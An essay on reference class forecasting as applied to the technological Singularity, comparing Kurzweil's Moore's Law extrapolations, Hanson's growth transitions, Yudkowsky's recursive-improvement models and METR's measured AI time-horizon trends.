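# Choosing a Reference Class for Forecasting the Singularity: Moore's Law, the Agricultural Revolution and Their Rivals

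## What a reference class forecast is, and what is being forecast

Reference class forecasting means predicting how something will turn out from the record of similar past cases, which are called the reference class. To predict how far a new railway will run over budget, a forecaster looks up how far other railways did and expects much the same. The technological Singularity is a hypothetical future break to much faster technological or economic change, which most writers on it expect artificial intelligence to bring about. No Singularity has happened yet, so forecasters have to use cases of other kinds. The futurist Ray Kurzweil uses Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The economist Robin Hanson uses the transitions to farming and to industry. Other writers use failed prophecies of a new world, or the origin of life. These forecasts range from a world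 economy that doubles every month to no change at all.

### Inside and outside views

Reference class forecasting grew out of research by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on why people misjudge their own plans. Their paper *Intuitive Prediction* (1977) distinguishes information about the single case from information about the distribution of outcomes in similar cases. For a new novel, the first kind includes the author, style and plot, and the second is how well novels usually sell. People rely on the first kind even when they have little of it. An inside view is a forecast based on the details and causes of the case itself, while an outside view sets those details aside and is based on how similar cases turned out.

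In the 1970s Kahneman belonged to a team that was writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools. The members each estimated how long the work would take, and their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had needed. He said that about 40% of them had given up, and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. He also thought the present team was slightly below average. He had known all this when he made his own estimate. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and Kahneman recalled in McKinsey Quarterly that nobody ever used the textbook.

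Psychologists have since reproduced this "planning fallacy", the habit of expecting one's own project to go to plan while knowing that most such projects run late. The forum essay *Planning Fallacy* describes a study of Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked, the students said they usually finished such work one day before the deadline, so they already knew what they needed to take the outside view but did not use it.

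*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) measured the effect in 37 Canadian psychology students who were close to finishing a thesis. On average, the students predicted that they needed another 33.9 days, but they took 55.5. Fewer than half finished even by the date they gave when asked to assume that everything went as badly as it could. The predictions were too early overall but still informative, since students who named later dates tended to finish later (a correlation of 0.77).

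Another experiment in the same paper tested the remedy. The researchers gave 123 students a computer exercise that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. Students in a control group predicted, on average, that they would finish in 5.5 days and took 6.8. Students who first recalled their past assignments were barely more accurate, predicting 5.3 days and taking 6.3. A third group worked out when they would finish if they behaved as usual and described how that might happen. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0. Yet the typical error for an individual student was about two days in all three groups. Making people connect the past with the present task removed the optimism but left the predictions as scattered as before, now too late as often as too early. The method therefore helps someone who makes many forecasts more than someone who makes a single forecast of a one-time event.

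### The procedure

Kahneman and Dan Lovallo applied the argument to business decisions in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), and the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned it into a tool for public works. His *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006) gives three steps. The forecaster first chooses a class of past projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison, then finds the distribution of outcomes in that class, and finally places the new project in it.

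For example, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi gathered data on 172 completed road projects and looked at how far each had overrun its budget. The overrun was 32% or less in 80% of them, so a manager who will accept a one-in-five risk of overspending on a motorway estimated at £100 million should ask for £132 million. For rail, the same risk requires an extra 57%. In October 2004 the engineering firm Ove Arup applied the rail figures to a planned tram line in Edinburgh, which the promoter had estimated would cost about £320 million, including an allowance for surprises. Arup calculated that the project would need £400 million to have an 80% chance of staying within budget.

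On average, rail projects in Flyvbjerg's data cost 44.7% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and roads 20.4% more, and the forecasts had not improved in 70 years. The method depends on this lack of improvement, because past overruns are a guide to new ones only while their causes stay the same. His paper came too early to report whether projects stayed within their corrected budgets. In a later summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Buehler wrote that the procedure has made forecasts for large construction projects more accurate. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016) lists Britain, the Netherlands, Hong Kong, Denmark and Switzerland among its users.

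Kahneman and Tversky's original version keeps some of the inside view. An editor's hunch is that a book will sell 12,000 copies, and books of its kind average 4,000. If the editor can say which of two manuscripts will sell better 80% of the time, his hunches have a predictive value of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfection. The corrected forecast is the class average plus that fraction of the gap:

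4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

If his hunches were worthless, the fraction would be zero and the forecast would be the class average, 4,000. So in a field where nobody has shown any skill at prediction, the choice of class determines nearly the whole forecast.

### One case, many classes

Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a reference class the reference class problem. John Venn pointed out in *The Logic of Chance* (1866) that any single thing has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. The frequency of an outcome can differ from one class to the next.

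Suppose that a commuter wants to know the chance that her train will be late on a snowy Monday, and that she has a log of 250 working days (the figures are invented):

| Class | Days | Late | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| All working days | 250 | 25 | 10% |
| Mondays | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Snowy days | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Snowy Mondays | 2 | 0 | 0% |

All four frequencies are correct. Hans Reichenbach, in *The Theory of Probability* (1949), advised taking the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This rules out the last row, since two days are too few for reliable statistics, but it gives no way to choose between Mondays and snowy days, because neither class contains the other. Most people would pick snowy days because they know how snow delays trains. Their choice of class therefore relies on some knowledge of causes, which belongs to the inside view.

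Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that a version of the problem affects any account of probability with enough content to guide belief, not only those that define probability as frequency. His partial answer is to treat every probability as conditional. A commuter has one chance of being late given snow and another given that it is Monday, but no unconditional chance of being late. Hájek concedes that this doesn't tell the commuter which probability to act on.

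Kahneman and Tversky faced the same problem in their example of the editor, who could compare his book with others by the same author, on the same topic or of the same general type. They thought the topic might be the best compromise. They also accepted that some problems are "essentially unique", with little or no useful record of similar cases, such as forecasting the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 or the date of a cure for leukemia. Flyvbjerg says much the same of new and unfamiliar technologies, and adds that an outside view may miss outcomes that lie beyond all precedent. A Singularity would be both a new technology and an outcome without precedent.

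According to *Model Combination and Adjustment*, a forum post on inside and outside views, an outside view works best when the past cases share a causal structure with the new one. For example, single-processor speed had risen for decades through successive kinds of hardware, which suggested that it would keep rising. An inside view based on power use and heat suggested trouble around 2005, and the rise broke down in 2004. The inside view's success is less clear-cut, however, because a commenter who checked the semiconductor industry's roadmaps found warnings of a possible wall in 2003–2005 but nobody who had firmly predicted one, and the roadmaps continued to include over-optimistic speed targets.

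### What would count as a Singularity

Before choosing a class, a forecaster has to say what the forecast is about, because "Singularity" has several meanings. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, credits the term to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who introduced it in 1983, and repeats the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's division of its uses into three schools. For Kurzweil's school, the Singularity is accelerating technological change. For Vinge's, it is a horizon beyond which prediction fails because minds greater than human ones are in charge. The third school goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could then design a better one still, and so on, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers takes this third sense as the core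 one.

Hanson uses "singularity" in yet another sense, to mean a jump in the economy's growth rate like those that came with farming and industry. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, insists on distinguishing this from Good's intelligence explosion. In one of Hanson's models, firms run software copies of human brains as workers, and world output comes to double within months instead of the present fifteen years or so, although no mind in the model is smarter than a human. Growth could therefore explode without an intelligence explosion, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

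A forecaster can also ask three separate questions about any of these events: whether it will happen, when, and how fast things will move once it does. The curriculum expert could answer the first two from memory of other teams: 40% never finish, and the rest take seven to ten years. Few of the classes that people propose for the Singularity provide evidence on two of the questions. A list of failed prophecies, for example, is evidence about whether the event will happen, but not about how fast things will move afterward. Published dates also refer to different events, so they aren't all forecasts of the same thing. Chalmers collects several: Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, Vinge greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, Yudkowsky in 1996 a singularity by 2021 (an estimate he later disowned), and Kurzweil human-level AI by 2030. A singularity might follow human-level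 AI by days or by decades.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

When the past cases are doublings of some growing quantity, the forecast depends heavily on the shape of the growth curve. Growth is exponential if the doubling time stays constant, and hyperbolic if the doubling time shrinks as the quantity rises.

In Yudkowsky's example, computers double in speed every 18 months while human engineers design them. Programs running on those computers then replace the engineers. After the first doubling, the programs think twice as fast, so they finish the next 18 months of work in 9 months, and the 18 months of work after that in 4.5.

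| Doublings | Speed (start = 1) | Months elapsed, exponential | Months elapsed, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 4 | 36 | 27 |
| 3 | 8 | 54 | 31.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 72 | 33.75 |
| 5 | 32 | 90 | 34.88 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 180 | 35.96 |

The last column stays below 36 because 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … adds up to 36. In exponential growth, the speed s rises at a rate proportional to itself, so ds/dt = ks. Faster engineers add another factor of s, which gives ds/dt = ks². The solution that fits the table is s = 36/(36 − t), with t in months. It has a singularity in the strict mathematical sense at t = 36, where the denominator is zero.

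Neither Yudkowsky nor Chalmers takes the infinity literally. Chalmers notes that it is physically impossible, and Yudkowsky offers the curve as a naive extrapolation with a hint of truth in it, since faster researchers should make for faster research. The formula must stop being true by the date at which it gives infinity. The two curves are also hard to tell apart early on. In the example they differ by at most about 6% during the first 18 months, which is less than the noise in most historical data, but by month 36 one has reached 4 and the other has gone to infinity.

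### Everyone's obvious class

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper compares several rival reference classes. Kurzweil thought the obvious class was Moore's Law. Hanson thought it was the handful of earlier jumps in growth, from which he had concluded in 2008 that another was perhaps already due and that the economy would then double every week to month. A writer on an internet forum put the Singularity among "beliefs in coming of a new world", a class with a success rate of 0%, and accused anyone who answered differently of taking an inside view. Yudkowsky complained about the outside view that "everyone who uses it seems to come up with a different reference class", and with a different answer. He took this disagreement as a sign that they were all extrapolating across too large a gap.

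He was a party to the dispute, having argued with Hanson for years in favour of causal models. Some of the spread also arises simply because the three men were answering different questions. Kurzweil's class gives a date and Hanson's mainly a speed, so both could be right, but the forum writer's zero is incompatible with either.

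## Moore's Law as the reference class

Gordon Moore, later chairman of Intel, estimated in the mid-1960s that engineers could double the number of transistors on a chip every 12 months. In the mid-1970s he changed the figure to 24 months. Kurzweil extended the trend from transistors to computation in general, and projected it forward to the point where computers surpass the human brain in computing power. He expects human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. He defines the Singularity as technological change so rapid that it breaks the continuity of human history, and he ties its date to a particular amount of computing power.

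### Five technologies on one curve

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plots speed per $1,000 in constant dollars for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The machines used five technologies in turn: electromechanical calculators like those of the 1890 US census, the relays of wartime code-breaking machines, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits, which are the only one of the five that Moore's Law describes.

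His points curved upward on a scale where growth at a constant rate makes a straight line. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. It took 90 years to reach one million instructions per second for $1,000, and by 2001 each day added another million.

Kurzweil treats the five technologies as cases of one law because each generation of tools helps to make the next. Engineers design new chips on computers that contain the old ones. Success also attracts money, so spending rises along with capability and the growth rate increases. He calls this the law of accelerating returns and applies it to every evolutionary process, including life. The first cells took billions of years, the body plans of the Cambrian period tens of millions, *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands, and the World Wide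 Web less than a decade.

The forecast depends heavily on how wide the class is. A class limited to integrated circuits covers a single technology, and Kurzweil himself expected its growth to end by 2019. Widening the class to all of computing provides a century of data, including four times when a new technology took over from one that was nearing its limits.

His model of the process is short. The power of computers, V, is proportional to the accumulated knowledge of how to build them, W, and knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V. That gives dV/dt = kV, which is ordinary exponential growth. If spending also grows exponentially, at a rate n, the equation becomes

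dV/dt = k·e^(nt)·V.

The logarithm of V then grows exponentially too, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth. It is faster than any ordinary exponential but, unlike hyperbolic growth, stays finite at every date. Kurzweil himself says that his Singularity looks like a jump to infinity only from today's point of view.

### From a curve to a date

To get a date from the curve, Kurzweil needs a figure for the brain. He multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each, and by 200 calculations per second in each connection:

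10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

He then fits a formula to his machines. If C is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year y,

log₁₀ C = 6 × 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11.

The formula gives a logarithm of −5 for 1900, or one calculation every 28 hours, and 9.4 for 2000, or 2.5 billion calculations a second. The brain's 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second have a logarithm of 16.3, so the curve reaches that level when 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) equals 27.3/6 = 4.55, late in 2023. The same formula gives 2049 for the combined power of ten billion brains, and both dates match those in his essay.

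If the brain performs 1,000 times as many calculations as Kurzweil thinks, the date moves from 2023 to 2032. A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings, and by then each doubling on his curve takes 11 months or less, which is why he can say that errors of several orders of magnitude hardly matter. Such errors matter more if computing doubles at a slower, steady rate. The last two columns below start from the same 2.5 billion in 2000 but hold the doubling time fixed.

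| Calculations per second in a brain | Kurzweil's accelerating curve | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10¹³ | 2014 | 2019 | 2025 |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2023 | 2034 | 2045 |
| 2 × 10¹⁹ | 2032 | 2049 | 2065 |

Replacing his curve with a 24-month doubling delays the middle date by 22 years, more than twice the effect of a thousandfold error in the estimate for the brain. His projections after 2000 also assume special circuits that run brain-like calculations at a hundredth of the usual cost, which he estimates brings the date forward by about six years.

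Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, estimates that simulating every detail of every neuron would take 10¹⁹ calculations per second, and that reproducing what the brain does would take 1,000 times fewer, or 10¹⁶. He prefers the lower figure because researchers had already modelled parts of the brain, such as the regions that process sound, with far less computation than a cell-by-cell copy would need. The doubling time also depends on what he measures. He reports that the number of elements per square millimetre of chip doubles every 2.7 years, memory per dollar every 1.5 years, and overall price-performance about every year.

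The date 2045 comes from Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. He expected that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and that the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computers. One year's new machines would perform 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ calculations per second, the same as ten billion human brains. He thought that matching humanity was too small a change to call a Singularity. By the mid-2040s, he calculated, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and one year's new machines would have a billion times the computing power of all human brains combined.

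Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes 30 doublings. If they run from 2031 to 2045, each takes less than six months, twice the fastest pace on Kurzweil's chart of the past. At one doubling a year, the same threshold arrives around 2061, and at one every two years, around 2091. Exponential growth at a constant rate would therefore not be enough to reach it by 2045, and the rate would have to keep rising. The forecast growth is also uneven. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of one brain around 2020 and only ten brains by the early 2030s, before the billionfold increase.

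Kurzweil's date of 2029 depends on software as well. He accepts that hardware is necessary for human-level AI but not sufficient, and in 2001 he thought the best way to get the software was to copy the brain's. Researchers would slice and scan a frozen brain, later scan living ones, and turn the scans into working models. He expected an effective model by the mid-2020s and machines that could pass for human in conversation by 2029. The essay also briefly mentions another route, in which neural networks would learn to read during the 2010s and then work through all the world's literature. The development of language models in the 2020s was much closer to this route than to brain scanning.

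His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps both dates. The book chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) criticizes him for treating the trend as proof that the Singularity is inevitable. Yudkowsky objects to using the trend for dates at all. In an interview reproduced on the web page *yudkowsky disagreement with kurzweil* (2016), he says that AI is a software problem and that nobody can time it with Moore's Law. He makes the same point in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* with a joke law, under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could work out when the Earth would end, because nobody knows today's minimum. Kurzweil does have a figure for his threshold, but it is for the brain, and a program that works differently might need much more or much less computation.

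### The S-curve objection

Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts markets and technologies, argues that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential. He expects growth to follow a logistic curve, or S-curve, which begins like an exponential and flattens as it nears a ceiling. World population and American oil production both seemed to rise exponentially before levelling off.

A quantity N on a logistic curve grows at the rate r(1 − N/L), where r is the initial growth rate and L is the ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling it grows only 1% more slowly than an exponential would, a difference too small to detect in data as scattered as Kurzweil's 49 machines. A good exponential fit to past data therefore can't rule out a ceiling. Kurzweil talks of a "knee" in the curve, after which growth turns nearly vertical. Modis answers that a logistic quantity at its knee has only a factor of 100 left to grow,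 or fewer than seven doublings. But it is hard to know where to start counting, because a true exponential has no knee. The point where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the graph.

Kurzweil agrees with Modis about individual technologies. He calls Moore's Law an S-curve and expected it to flatten once transistors were a few atoms wide. But he argues that as one technology stalls, engineers turn to another, and the stacked S-curves look like a single exponential. For the sixth technology he proposed three-dimensional circuits, possibly made from carbon nanotubes. He also thinks the final limit is very far away, estimating that a kilogram of matter could perform about 10⁴² calculations per second without producing much heat.

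Kurzweil can cite the physical limit against the worry that growth must soon run out of resources, but this doesn't show that engineers will reach the limit on schedule. His only evidence for that is the four earlier handovers from one computing technology to the next. He also chose computing after it had already kept growing for a century. Someone plotting human space travel in 1969, the year of the first Moon landing, might have drawn an equally steep curve, but no new technology arrived to continue it.

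In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) tried to judge such patterns by asking how easily different events could have broken them. They found few plausible events that would have stopped the growth of computing described by Moore's Law, as long as technological civilization, and perhaps free markets, survived. They found the wider law of accelerating returns more fragile. A meteor could have delayed the evolution of life by millions of years, the ancient Greeks could have started a small industrial revolution, and a worse Black Death could have ruined Europe before the Renaissance. They also found no evolutionary biologist or cosmologist who endorsed the law, and they suggested reading it as a literary device.

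The computer scientist Scott Aaronson similarly complains in *The Singularity Is Far* that Kurzweil sees curves like Moore's everywhere, even in economic output and the resolution of brain scans. Kurzweil claims, for example, that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. But according to figures Yudkowsky cites, the part of US growth that economists credit to better methods, rather than more labour or capital, fell from 0.75% a year before the 1970s to 0.25% afterward. The case for using computing as a reference class is much stronger than the case for using technology as a whole.

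### After 2004

Kurzweil's yearly doubling of computing power combined two effects. Every 24 months, engineers fitted twice as many transistors on a chip, and the circuits ran twice as fast because the electrons had a shorter distance to travel. Together, these quadrupled computing power every 24 months.

Heat nearly stopped the gains in clock speed in 2004. Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 billion cycles per second that year. Twenty years later Intel's fastest desktop chip ran at 6.2 billion, whereas doubling every 24 months would have brought it to almost 4,000 billion. Later chips did more work in each cycle, so clock speed understates the gain in serial speed (how fast a processor carries out steps one after another), but serial speed also fell behind the old trend.

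Serial speed levelled off, as Modis would have expected. Computation per dollar kept growing because manufacturers began putting many processors on one chip and running them at the same time. They took this furthest in graphics processors, which they first designed for video games. In an updated version of Kurzweil's chart, the seven latest machines are all Nvidia graphics processors. Growth therefore continued after one method stalled, as Kurzweil had predicted, but not through the technology he had named, since graphics processors are still silicon integrated circuits. They also help only with work that can be split into many pieces and done simultaneously. Neural networks split very well, so this limitation matters less for a forecast about AI.

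Transistor density kept to its trend longer than serial speed did. Yudkowsky described it as still on track in 2013, but it has slowed since. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which began volume production of its "2-nanometre" chips in late 2025, claims they fit about 15% more transistors into a given area than its process from two years earlier. Moore's 24-month doubling would have required a 100% increase.

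Kurzweil's formula predicts that $1,000 of 2001 money would buy 5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second in 2025. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card, launched that January at $1,999, has a rated peak of about 105 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second. Adjusted for inflation, that is roughly 10¹⁴ operations per second for the same money, or about 500 times less than predicted. Neural networks can often use much less precise 4-bit arithmetic, for which Nvidia advertises 3,352 trillion operations per second, and by that measure the card falls short by a factor of about 17. Both comparisons slightly overstate how much computation the money buys, because the card needs a computer around it and real programs seldom reach the rated peak.

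Measured from the formula's value for 2000, the card implies a doubling every 20 months in ordinary arithmetic, or every 15 months in crude arithmetic. At those rates, $1,000 would buy Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second between 2028 and 2037, instead of in 2023. A delay of 5 to 14 years is not disastrous for a forecast made in 2001. But Kurzweil expected the doubling time to keep shrinking from one year, and it has lengthened instead. His calculation for 2045 requires it to fall below six months.

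### When machines do the research

Growth might speed up again if machines took over the engineering. Yudkowsky raised this with Kurzweil when they first met, around 2001. Kurzweil's graph extended the historical trend through the points where $1,000 buys the computing power of one human brain, a thousand brains and a billion brains. Yudkowsky asked whether it made sense to extend a trend set by human engineers into a time when minds had a billion times as much computing power.

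Kurzweil replied that superhuman machines were what would keep Moore's Law going. He also seemed to suggest that the difficulty of improving chips might grow at the same rate as their designers' ability to solve problems, which would leave the timetable unchanged. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match, but added that Kurzweil had been answering on the spot and might have changed his mind since.

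Yudkowsky argues that the trend measures how fast human engineers worked, so faster engineers should produce a faster trend. This is a version of the Lucas critique, which holds that an observed regularity may fail once the conditions that produced it change. An opponent could answer that nobody has measured the "difficulty" of improving transistors, whereas the transistors themselves are easy to count. Yudkowsky concedes that difficulty is hard to observe, but thinks that some such quantity must exist. If it had always risen steeply enough to cancel the advantage of much faster researchers, human engineers should not have managed exponential progress. To cancel that advantage later, it would have to start rising more steeply just as machines took over the research, which would be a coincidence.

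The regularity could have a more ordinary source in the industry's own planning. Kurzweil quotes Randy Isaac, a head of research at IBM, calling Moore's Law "a set of industry expectations and goals". Yudkowsky likewise wonders whether Intel adjusted its research budget to stay on schedule, which would make the trend look smoother than the underlying difficulty. Intel did spend exponentially more money and researcher-hours on successive generations of chips, although computing power grew faster than the spending.

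The disagreement also turns on one line of Kurzweil's model. In *Singularity is Near Appendix*, as in the 2001 essay, he makes computer power proportional to knowledge, so that each discovery adds a fixed amount of power. He described this in 2001 as a conservative assumption, because in practice most innovations multiply power by some factor. Suppose that they do, so that V = e^W, and that knowledge still accumulates in proportion to V. In suitable units this gives

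dW/dt = e^W,

which is the equation Yudkowsky uses, and it reaches infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil's smooth curve past human intelligence therefore depends on an assumption that he himself thought too cautious.

Yudkowsky's sum of 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months assumes that the programs doing the research wait for each full doubling before they move to faster machines. Suppose instead that they benefit from every small improvement at once. Let t be calendar time in months and x the subjective time of the researchers, meaning the months of work that they have experienced. Computing speed doubles every 18 months of their work, so

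dx/dt = 2^(x/18), which gives t = (18/ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−x/18)).

As x grows without limit, t approaches 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. The first doubling takes 13 months, the next 6.5, and so on.

Neither 36 months nor 26 is a forecast. The ten-month difference comes entirely from a guess about how often the programs upgrade. Both figures count from the day machines take over all the research, and the equation doesn't predict when that will happen. The equation also assumes that only thinking takes time, although chipmakers have to build factories and wait for experiments.

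Yudkowsky's early date of 2021, which he later disowned, came from this kind of calculation. The blog post *eliezer s yudkowsky and singularity* quotes the argument, which combines a two-year doubling with an estimate of the brain's processing power. A 1998 mailing-list post, *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, claims less for this kind of reasoning. It calls it a "least-case argument", meant for people who accept that radical change is possible but assume it will come at a comfortable speed.

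Present-day engineering shows little sign of such a loop. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky guesses that if Intel's engineers worked on computers from a later decade, the doubling time would fall from 18 months to about 17, because computing power isn't what limits their work, though he admits that one would have to ask Intel. If he is right, this counts against Kurzweil's model, in which knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, but not against Yudkowsky's own scenario, in which the researchers themselves think faster.

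### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, made predictions for 2009 that outsiders have been able to check. Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to work through the statements in random order, counting a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. The volunteers returned 531 verdicts:

| Verdict | Number | Share |
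|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |
| Could not decide | 58 | 11% |

A second group of volunteers, working without randomization, was harsher and judged 57% of the predictions false or weakly false. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned had found 102 of 108 predictions correct, or 127 of 147.

The 43% of favourable verdicts impressed Armstrong and colleagues because many of the predictions were specific. One was that people would combine idle computers on the internet into virtual supercomputers with the hardware capacity of a human brain. They took the result as support for extrapolating exponential trends in computing. The gap between Kurzweil's own scores and theirs worried them more, since someone who counts most of his misses as hits will not learn much from them. They advise paying more attention to his model than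 to his judgement. However, the score is only indirect evidence for the model, because many of the predictions were about how people would use computers, which a correct hardware curve doesn't determine.

His predictions for 2019 included a $4,000 computer equal to a human brain, displays that projected images directly into the eye, and a life expectancy of over 100. Life expectancy in 2019 was about 73 worldwide and 84 in Japan, among the highest of any country.

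In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil said that a dollar bought a billion times as much computation as it had when he was a student at MIT, and that "we'll do it again in the next 25 years". Another billionfold gain by 2034 would require computation per dollar to double every ten months. At the post-2000 doubling time of 15 to 20 months, the gain over those 25 years would be between thirty thousandfold and a millionfold.

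## Measured trends in AI capability as the reference class

In 2001 Kurzweil had to forecast machine intelligence from the price of hardware. Forecasters can now extrapolate from the performance of AI models. Their past cases are the models that companies have released since 2019. They plot each model's measured ability against its release date and extend the line. They don't have to guess how many calculations a brain performs, and the trend includes progress in software, which Moore's Law leaves out.

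The method needs a scale that can measure both a 2019 model and a 2026 model, and most tests don't provide one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon master each new test, and researchers then write a harder one whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their capability by how long tasks take humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time skilled humans typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The researchers chose task length because AI systems seemed to struggle more with long sequences of actions than with single steps, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

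The web page where METR keeps its results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, and falls back on expert estimates where it has no reliable ones. The AI model, equipped with software tools, then attempts each task six times. Finally, the researchers fit a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

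p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a three-hour task and a 20% chance on a 48-hour one.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. Models usually finish several times faster than humans do. A model's even chance of success at its horizon is also an average across tasks, not its chance on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

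Kwa and colleagues estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes, and found that the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. An exponential curve fitted the horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR rejects an S-curve because it has seen no slowdown and because small differences in early data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. Modis's objection to Kurzweil faces the same difficulty with estimating a ceiling.

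### Which models to count

"Time Horizon 1.1" (METR, 2026), published in January, enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228. On the new set, GPT-4 (March 2023) had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) had a time horizon of 320 minutes. The horizon doubled about every 196 days for models released since 2019, every 131 days for those since 2023, and every 89 days for those since 2024.

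Choosing a window is therefore another choice of reference class. The long window includes more models and spans several changes in how companies train them, much as Kurzweil's chart spanned five kinds of hardware. The short window covers the period when companies began to rely on reinforcement learning, where a model tries many answers and training rewards the ones that work. This method has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models since 2024 are the best guide to the next ones if companies can keep scaling up reinforcement learning, but the longer record is a better guide if the method gave only a one-time boost.

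A human working month is about 167 hours (2,000 hours a year divided by 12). Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, so it was log₂(167/12) = 3.8 doublings short of a month. The middle column below gives the date when each trend reaches 167 hours. The outer columns give the dates calculated from the ends of METR's 95% confidence interval for the model's horizon (5.3 to 66 hours).

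| Models counted | Doubling time | From 5.3 hours | From 12 hours | From 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | October 2028 | February 2028 | October 2026 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | November 2027 | June 2027 | July 2026 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | April 2027 | January 2027 | June 2026 |

Changing the window moves the middle date by 13 months. Uncertainty about a single model's score moves it by 10 months on the fastest trend and by two years on the slowest. The calculation also combines the 12-hour figure, which dates from after METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, with three doubling times from before the correction.

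The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because its estimates for versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, but METR reused the old scores for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them.

A further problem is that some doublings are harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A forecast that starts at 12 hours is entirely within the harder range, so the relevant pace is the one in that range. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet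 in February 2025 (60 minutes) to Opus 4.5 nine months later (320 minutes), the horizon doubled about every 113 days. At that rate it reaches 167 hours in April 2027, although two models are weak evidence for a rate.

Errors in the human times seem to matter less for the slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would move the dates in the table by three and a half to eight months. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which would affect the slope.

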